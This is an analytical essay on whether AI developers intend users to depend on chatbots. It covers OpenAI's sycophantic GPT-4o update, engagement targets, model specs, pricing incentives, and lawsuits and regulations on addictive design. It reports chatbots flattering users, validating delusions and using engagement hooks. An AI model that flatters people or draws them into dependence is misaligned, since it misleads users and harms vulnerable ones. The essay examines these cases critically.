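A free sample does show that the seller hopes people will want more, as when supermarkets hand out cheese. The pusher's samples are sinister because he knows the drug may take away the customer's power to refuse, but there is little evidence that writing tools do this. A pusher also stops giving the drug away once the customer is hooked, whereas ChatGPT still has a free version four years after its launch. The commentary was right about one source of profit, though, since the free version now carries advertising.

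### How a flattering update got out

The most detailed evidence about a developer's intentions concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April and withdrew within days. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

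OpenAI came to watch its audience more closely over time. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the newspaper that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. The decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

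HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update.

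The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers had said the model "felt" slightly off and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people responsible for tone had identified the problem and were discussing it. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review.

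OpenAI acknowledged that releasing the model was "the wrong call". It said it had to weigh good test results against "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. The testers had little formal power to prevent the release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release approval process, which also had no test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

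OpenAI's rollback shows its priorities more clearly than the release did. The company returned to GG, a version from late March, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. It did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

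### Which kind of responsibility this shows

The flattery seems to have begun as an accident. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Even Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who criticise the company severely, write that it "inadvertently" destabilised some users. But OpenAI went ahead with HH despite its testers' unease, which was a warning, if a vague one. It also accepted the flattery in GG, which its chief executive had publicly acknowledged, in exchange for better mathematics and code.

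It is less clear that OpenAI accepted dependence as well as flattery. Its study with MIT had linked heavy use to emotional dependence before HH came out, and its account of 2 May listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew of the risk but not its extent, partly because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so its ignorance does little to excuse it.

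Some OpenAI employees had foreseen problems years earlier. In 2020, people were falling in love with chatbots on Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought this was risky, while other staff argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. She later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI responded to the concern about Replika by parting ways with the company and, in 2021, banning developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, it decided to lift that ban for adult users of ChatGPT.

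Krueger's remark shows how awkward it is to say that a company foresees something. A researcher may foresee a harm that the managers who approve a product five years later have never considered. Dependence counts as a harm the company accepted only if the warning reached someone with the power to act on it, as the Model Behavior team's warning evidently did.

### A target of 5%

GPT-5 flattered people less than its predecessor and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

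The company could meet its target of 5% more daily users without anyone becoming dependent. If 1,000 people each use ChatGPT three days a week, about 429 of them use it on an average day. To raise that to 450, the company could find 50 more people who use it just as often, or persuade the existing 1,000 to use it 3.15 days a week, which is one extra day every six or seven weeks.

After OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering, some people liked it less, and the head of the product treated this as an emergency. In the same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users could now choose its personality. Bratman's pilots suggest that a company that had merely tolerated users' emotional attachment should have been pleased to see it weaken. OpenAI's response suggests that warmth was a means of getting people to return. But people can enjoy a warm manner without depending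 on it, and some of those who complained may have just found GPT-5 unpleasant to use.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. This is closer to an aim that should worry critics, because a person who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague may lose the habit of asking colleagues. Still, a company can want to replace human interaction without wanting people to be helpless when its product fails, just as a taxi firm can compete with walking without wanting its customers to be unable to walk.

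These documents show that OpenAI wanted people to come back often and probably used a friendly manner to achieve this, but not that it wanted them to be unable to stay away. They also have very little to do with writing. The arguments inside OpenAI were about flattery, companionship and mental health, and neither account mentions anyone worrying or hoping that users would lose their writing skills.

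### What the developers promise

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it did not aim to hold people's attention. It cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and it considered less time in the product often a sign of success. It also said that it tracks how often people return, and defended this on the grounds that they come back because ChatGPT is useful.

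People return to things they find useful, but they also return to things they can't manage without, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who used ChatGPT for three months to learn how to write a good job application, and then left, would count as a loss by this measure, even though she had done what she came for.

The general principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how its models should behave, call the assistant a tool to empower people and promise to maximise their autonomy where that is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the addition of two sections that bear on dependence. The first, "No other objectives", was added in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial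 time-on-site". The second, "Respect real-world ties", was added in October 2025 and discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. It belongs to the highest level of rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to either section.

The wording leaves OpenAI considerable room for interpretation. It has promised only to avoid optimising for time that does not benefit the user, and someone has to judge which time that is. "Respect real-world ties", as OpenAI summarises it, is about loneliness and attachment, so it would not cover a student who feels nothing for ChatGPT but can no longer write an essay without it. The principle of autonomy could even work against her if respecting her freedom means writing every essay she asks for.

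Anthropic addresses this kind of reliance more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its models to have. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and "we don't return to such friends because we feel a compulsion to."

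This standard is close to the one that suited the dyslexic solicitor, and it is just as hard to apply to people who have never learned to do the work alone. Claude also has to guess what someone would endorse from a few lines of text. A fourteen-year-old who pastes in an essay question looks much like an adult who needs a sample answer. Askell and Carlsmith also warn Claude against lecturing people or giving them a watered-down version of what they asked for, so in a doubtful case Claude has reason to write the essay.

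Both companies acknowledge commercial pressure in these documents. OpenAI hopes that people ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul", and the constitution describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success. In a post on emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic named AI companies' business incentives as one reason chatbots might come to exploit people's feelings.

### Do the products keep the promises?

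OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can inadvertently teach them to break it. Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that Claude may fall short of its constitution. These admissions are honest, but they make the companies' promises hard to test, because a company can describe any lapse as a training error. It is more useful to check which lapses a company corrects and how quickly.

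OpenAI has corrected several of these problems. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In its published example, users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". In March 2026 it updated ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce what OpenAI calls "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…".

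That last correction is mixed evidence about intent. OpenAI found a habit that kept people talking and reduced it, which a company relying on the habit would be unlikely to do. But by then it had been promising for six months not to optimise for useless time, and ChatGPT was still using hints to keep people talking, as did the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Training on approval could easily have produced the habit without anyone intending it.

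The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor. But the model still faltered when people told it they felt addicted to chatbots, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. When it gave Claude a memory, it added instructions meant to keep users from becoming dependent. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the concern misplaced for that model and the instructions "quite bad". Whether or not they worked, a company that wanted dependence would have had no reason to write them. Yet in Huang and colleagues' deliberately provocative tests, Claude Opus 4.6 often used engagement hooks, presumably more often than a trusted friend would have.

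### What heavy use costs and earns

Promises are easier to keep when they are profitable, and whether a company profits from heavy use depends on how it charges. In simplified form, what it earns from one user in a month is

profit = F + (r − c) × m

where F is a fixed fee, r is the revenue from each message, c is the cost of answering it, and m is the number of messages. Suppose that answering a message costs 1 cent. The other figures in the table are also invented.

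| How the company charges | 500 messages a month | 3,000 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20, no adverts | $15 profit | $10 loss |
| Free, with adverts worth 1.5 cents a message | $2.50 profit | $15 profit |
| 2 cents a message | $5 profit | $30 profit |

Under a flat subscription, heavy users cost the company money, so it profits most from customers who pay every month but rarely use the tool. With advertising, the company earns more from heavy use, as long as the adverts bring in more than the answers cost. Charging by use, as drug dealers do, rewards the company most directly for increasing use.

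A subscription still gives the company a reason to want dependence, because dependent users are slow to cancel. With the same invented figures, someone who sends 500 messages a month and leaves after five months produces $75 in profit. Someone who sends 1,500 a month and feels unable to cancel for 40 months produces $200, although each month is less profitable. A flat fee therefore gives the company a reason to discourage heavy use, but not dependence. The most profitable customer would be someone who seldom uses the tool but feels unable to cancel.

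OpenAI now earns money in all three ways. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in September that advertising supports free access to ChatGPT, while subscriptions and usage-based charges let customers spend more as they find more value. "Our business model lets us earn revenue as that use grows," she wrote. One of OpenAI's own models also helped cut the cost of running its services by 20%, which weakens the reason to discourage heavy use under a flat fee.

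Friar also reported that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. This is what one would expect of people learning to use a versatile tool, and ChatGPT itself improved in the meantime, though a critic could call it a rising dose. Friar does not say whether the 50% figure includes people who stopped using ChatGPT within the six months. If not, some of the growth comes from light users dropping out of the average.

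OpenAI could want heavy users even while it loses money on them. It needs enormous investment, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its success partly means continually increasing how many people use ChatGPT and pay for it.

However, a financial incentive to keep people using a product doesn't prove that its developer intends to make them dependent. The move to advertising gives OpenAI a stronger motive to keep people talking to ChatGPT than it had when the Psychiatric Times commentary appeared. Whether OpenAI acts on that motive can be judged by which version of ChatGPT it releases when the one that helps people most is not the one they use most.

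### What the technical documents leave out

If developers regarded dependence as a serious risk, they would probably discuss it when describing their models' dangers. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked whether they do for seven families of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. They searched the developers' technical reports, model cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords, then read the matching passages to check whether each word had the relevant meaning. They used terms such as "deskill" and "offload" for deskilling, and "addictive", "over-reliance", "dependence" and "dopamine" for addiction.

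They used a low threshold, counting a document as considering a risk if its authors discussed it, tested for it or said they meant to reduce it. Even by that standard, deskilling and addiction were "distinctly underplayed". Developers considered discrimination and hate speech from the start, and in the last two years of the period they paid growing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

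Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. Companies focus first on what the law requires and what makes customers trust the product. They also prefer to address dangers that are easy to identify. A rater can spot a racist sentence in a single reply, but the loss of a skill becomes visible only over months and outside the chat. Companies also have no clear financial reason to build chatbots that encourage people to stop using them, since this would directly reduce traffic.

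The survey probably understates what developers have said. A keyword search misses discussions that use different words, and Chalkidis and Søgaard call their findings a baseline that only formal audits could complete. Their method was also designed for documents about particular models, but the clearest passages on reliance are in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. OpenAI's 2023 warning about lost skills did appear in the kind of document they were looking for, so "rarely" would be fairer than "never".

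This neglect is weak evidence for the accusation that developers use dependence as a means to an end. A company whose plan relied on dependence would have to study it carefully, though it might well keep the results private. The thin coverage fits better with developers who hadn't thought much about lost skills, or who had thought of them once, written a sentence and moved on. OpenAI, at least, could not have been completely surprised by the problem, because it had written a sentence about it in 2023.

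### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Some critics would call this search for motives a waste of time. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who studied how organisations regulate themselves, used to say that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought an observer should begin with what organisations do rather than with their good intentions, and he saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. His maxim seems to imply that if ChatGPT makes people dependent, then that is its purpose, whatever OpenAI has written in the Model Spec.

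In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the maxim with counterexamples. A cancer hospital cures only some of its patients, but leaving the rest uncured is not its purpose. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but that is not why they are run. Systems have side effects, limited means and sometimes opponents, so anyone who infers their purpose from their results will mistake failures for intended outcomes. Alexander also disliked how people online often use the slogan to impute sinister motives.

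His objection refutes the quick argument about ChatGPT. ChatGPT corrects grammar, invents citations, helps some people learn fractions while keeping others from learning them, and uses a lot of electricity. The maxim gives no reason to call dependence its purpose rather than any of these other effects.

Defenders of Beer's saying replied that it corrects people who judge institutions by their mission statements. On a narrower reading, it applies only to results that persist after the people in charge know about them and could change them. That excludes the deaths a hospital can't prevent, but it includes the effects of a harmful feature that a company chooses to leave in place for years when it could cheaply remove it.

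In this form the maxim is a sensible rule for weighing evidence. By this rule, HH is weak evidence of intent, since OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, and GG is stronger evidence, since OpenAI kept it after Altman had admitted the problem. The strongest evidence would be a companion app that continued to send pleas to people who say goodbye, because Flourish shows that such an app can work without them.

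But a result can be known and avoidable without being intended. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and they could prevent many of those deaths by limiting cars to 20 miles an hour. They are responsible for that decision, but they don't make cars in order to kill people.

Beer's maxim is also about systems, and a system can regularly produce something that nobody in it wants. If "purpose" means only what ChatGPT does, dependence could be its purpose even if no one at OpenAI intended it, so a critic who uses the word that way is not accusing the developers of anything.

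## How do courts and lawmakers treat claims of addictive design?

American courts can usually rule on a case about addictive design without deciding what the company intended. A claimant has to show that the product was badly designed, or that its maker was careless or misled people, and none of these requires proof that anyone meant to cause harm.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must show about the company's state of mind |
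|---|---|
| Defective design | Usually nothing, because the court judges the product |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken more care, whether or not this one foresaw it |
| Consumer deception | Usually nothing, as long as the company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Fraud | The company knew that what it told people was false and wanted them to rely on it |

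Courts use two main tests for defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the second, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, and often consider whether a safer design was practicable. Neither test depends on the designer's intent, so a kettle whose handle melts fails both even if its designer meant well.

For negligence, the judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

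B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a writing tool with 100 million users ends its replies with teasing hints, and dropping them would cost the company $2 million a year. If the hints lead one user in 100,000 into trouble worth $20,000, the expected harm is $20 million, and keeping them is careless. If the trouble is worth only $1,000, the expected harm is $1 million, and keeping them is not careless. Juries rarely have such figures, but the company's motives don't appear in the formula at all.

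Legal terms that seem to require intent can require less. Florida can fine a company up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer protection act, which counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Fraud requires an intent to make people believe a false statement, but not an intent to addict them.

A company's state of mind matters more when a jury considers punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company. In California these require malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes both intent to injure someone and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company that foresaw users' dependence and accepted it could therefore face punitive damages even if it didn't intend that dependence.

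### How the social media cases set the pattern

A 1996 federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers for families and states therefore challenged the design of social media, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos, rather than the posts.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes two jury verdicts reached a day apart in March 2026. In one case, New Mexico argued that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million.

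The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on them as a child. Half of that was punitive damages, so the jurors must have found something worse than carelessness. But they did not have to apply clinical criteria for addiction, and their verdict is not evidence that most heavy Instagram users meet them.

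The gap between $6 million and $942 million helps explain why states bring consumer protection claims. An injured person can seek compensation only for her own injuries, plus any punitive damages, while a state can seek a penalty for every violation. At $10,000 each, 100,000 violations would cost a company $1 billion, although lawyers can dispute what counts as one violation.

In August 2026 Meta settled with most of the remaining states, agreeing to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the figure at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The measures do not bind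 its competitors, but Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. The settlement ended a trial already under way, so that jury never decided whether Meta had designed its products to addict children.

### The states turn to chatbots

Early in 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in the first state case against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits in their own courts.

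In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The suits are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include assisting violence and suicide, encouraging delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

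Dependence is a secondary concern in the states' argument. They cite flattery and imitation of human feeling by some OpenAI models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The states also list harm to critical thinking, but they give it much less attention than physical danger.

Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as claiming that "minors have become addicted to a tool that fakes human compassion". But the legal claims are only that OpenAI deceived consumers and broke a state law on protecting children online, so Texas could win on both without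 proving that any child is addicted.

Texas wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from releasing any new model there until an independent evaluator has approved it. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate when he filed the suit. His campaign had support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Paxton's candidacy and Musk's support are reasons to read the press release sceptically, but they have no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

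### What Florida says about engagement and knowledge

Almost the same wording about addicted minors had already appeared in June in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). The two states share an outside lawyer, Ashley Keller. The 83-page Florida complaint details what the state thinks OpenAI wanted and knew.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations and suggests new ones, that this is "purposeful", and that OpenAI gains training data and more expensive subscriptions from it. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's flattery to draw people into longer conversations. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the flattery in GPT-4o began as an unintended result of training.

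Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and came to believe, over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had made a mathematical discovery. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and that he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%. If the account is right, OpenAI earned money from a delusion that its product had encouraged. Showing that anyone at OpenAI planned this would still require internal documents.

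Elsewhere Florida is less sure about intent. It calls the design of ChatGPT's friendly manner towards adolescents reckless "at very best" and wilful "at worst". Lawyers often plead alternatives like this so that they can win on whichever is easier to prove. Florida doesn't have to prove recklessness or intent for its claims of negligence and defective design.

The complaint is weakest on what OpenAI knew about dependence. Its section on dangers that OpenAI and Altman allegedly knew about and ignored covers human extinction, engineered diseases, advice on committing crimes and the hurried testing of GPT-4o. It does not identify anyone at OpenAI who warned that users would become dependent or lose skills. The section quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 about criminal advice but omits the warning about lost skills that OpenAI published with that report. That warning would have been better evidence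 for this part of Florida's case.

Other documents may show what AI companies knew and intended. In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to AI companies to complain of flattering and delusional outputs that could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A company that received such a letter will struggle to argue that it could not have known of the risk. A larger group of states has been investigating OpenAI since June 2026, partly over user engagement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Internal messages about engagement would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI treated dependence as a way to increase engagement or as an unwanted side effect.

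### Where writing appears in the complaint

The Florida Attorney General's Office comes closest to addressing writing help in nine paragraphs on thinking skills. It alleges that a "loop of reliance," much the same as the one Hanna described, is destroying users' ability to learn. It cites research in which students who used ChatGPT for writing later showed weaker creative writing, and quotes a student who told researchers, "You don't need to (use) your brain."

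Florida relies mainly on the essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues. It writes that brain activity "was almost halved" and that 83% of AI users could not remember a passage they had just written. It also cites the four-week ChatGPT trial to support its claim that teenagers become dependent. Florida does not mention the weaknesses of either study, but OpenAI's lawyers should easily find experts to point them out.

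Florida's complaint also mentions lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings, including one in California who was fined $10,000. Florida uses these examples to show that ChatGPT is unreliable, not that anyone is addicted to it.

Private suits are even further from writing help. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy and two for adults who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT's design exploited their vulnerabilities to create dependency. The suits are expected to join a group of similar cases in San Francisco. In these cases, emotional reliance is part of the explanation for a death or illness, and the court would award compensation for that death or illness.

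### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. According to OpenAI figures reported by Levy, teenage users spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity.

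The average could hide heavy use by a few teenagers. If 95 teenagers spend five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spend 200 minutes, the average is still under 15 minutes. The second figure is reasonable evidence against the charge that ChatGPT is mainly a false friend, but not against the charge about thinking skills, because schoolwork is where a student would miss out on practice.

OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies as speech, that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The First Amendment argument had an early setback in another case in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI proceed and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Her ruling does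 not bind other judges. The argument is also weaker against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its product, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising.

### Could a writer sue?

Suppose a student has ChatGPT write her essays throughout secondary school, arrives at university unable to write one, and sues. She would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to leave her unable to write. She could point to the tutoring version of GPT-4 in the Turkish school trial as a safer design.

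She would have difficulty proving cause and damage. OpenAI would say that she chose to ask for whole essays, that other students used the same product to improve their writing, and that she might have written badly anyway. Negligence law mainly compensates people for injuries to body, mind and property, and a court might not count her failure to acquire a skill as any of these. If the court weighed risks against benefits, it would have to consider everyone the tool helps, including the dyslexic solicitor.

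A state suing for deception could avoid most of these problems. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to become a better writer while its own research showed that it made users worse writers, the state could argue that the advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable parent. It would not have to prove that any particular student had lost a skill or become addicted. But if the company had promised only quick, polished essays, the advertisement would have been true, and the state would need another legal basis for its suit.

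### Rules written with dependence in mind

Lawsuits apply existing law to new products. Some lawmakers have tried to write rules about dependence itself, but they differ on what to forbid.

| Rule | What it turns on | Would it reach an ordinary writing tool? |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | Design | No, though it may reach ChatGPT |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | Intention, design and effect | Only if the tool engages users emotionally |
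| The EU's ban on manipulative AI | Manipulative technique, with harm as either its aim or its effect | Yes, if it manipulates people and does significant harm |
| The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act | Probably design | It depends on the final wording |

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It applies regardless of why the operator designed the chatbot as it did. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

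An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The law as passed would do little for the student with the essays. It exempts software that people use only for purposes such as productivity, which should cover a program that just corrects or drafts text. It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because the same chatbot that writes a report can also act as a friend. Even if it does, a teenager who gets an essay from ChatGPT in ten minutes would never see the reminder.

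In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that address intention directly. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce addiction and dependence. This is the only one of the four rules that specifically forbids aiming for dependence. The draft is not law in force, and regulators often change the wording after consultation.

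A company could easily evade a ban that covered only its goals by writing "user satisfaction" in its plans and building the same product. The Chinese draft therefore adds duties that do not depend on motive. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence and intervene in serious cases. Emotional companion services must also let people leave easily, which would rule out the pleading replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. But the draft covers only services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it would not cover a program that rewrites cover letters, even if users came to depend on it.

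The European Union already has a broader rule in its AI Act. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, although its lawyers could argue that the word "purposefully" requires some intent.

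The act has no general exemption for productivity software, so the ban could apply to a writing tool. The ban applies more readily to changed judgement than to dependence. A company that secretly biased its autocomplete to turn people against a vaccine would be at serious risk of breaking it, because users would not notice the influence and could come to harm. But a company would probably not break it just because its customers had forgotten how to write a letter, since it had not manipulated them.

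The Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill gaps in European consumer law. The subjects of the European Commission's 2025 public consultation on it included addictive design, dark patterns, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The test in existing EU law on unfair commercial practices is whether a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's decisions, and it does not require proof of intent. A list of forbidden features would be easier to enforce than that test, because a regulator can see whether an app has an endless feed without measuring the feed's effect on users.

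Such a list could cover some writing tools, especially their subscriptions and any teasing offers at the end of a reply. Lawmakers would have more trouble listing the feature most likely to weaken people's skills, which is that the tool does the whole job on request. Few would want to ban that feature, since most customers are paying for it.
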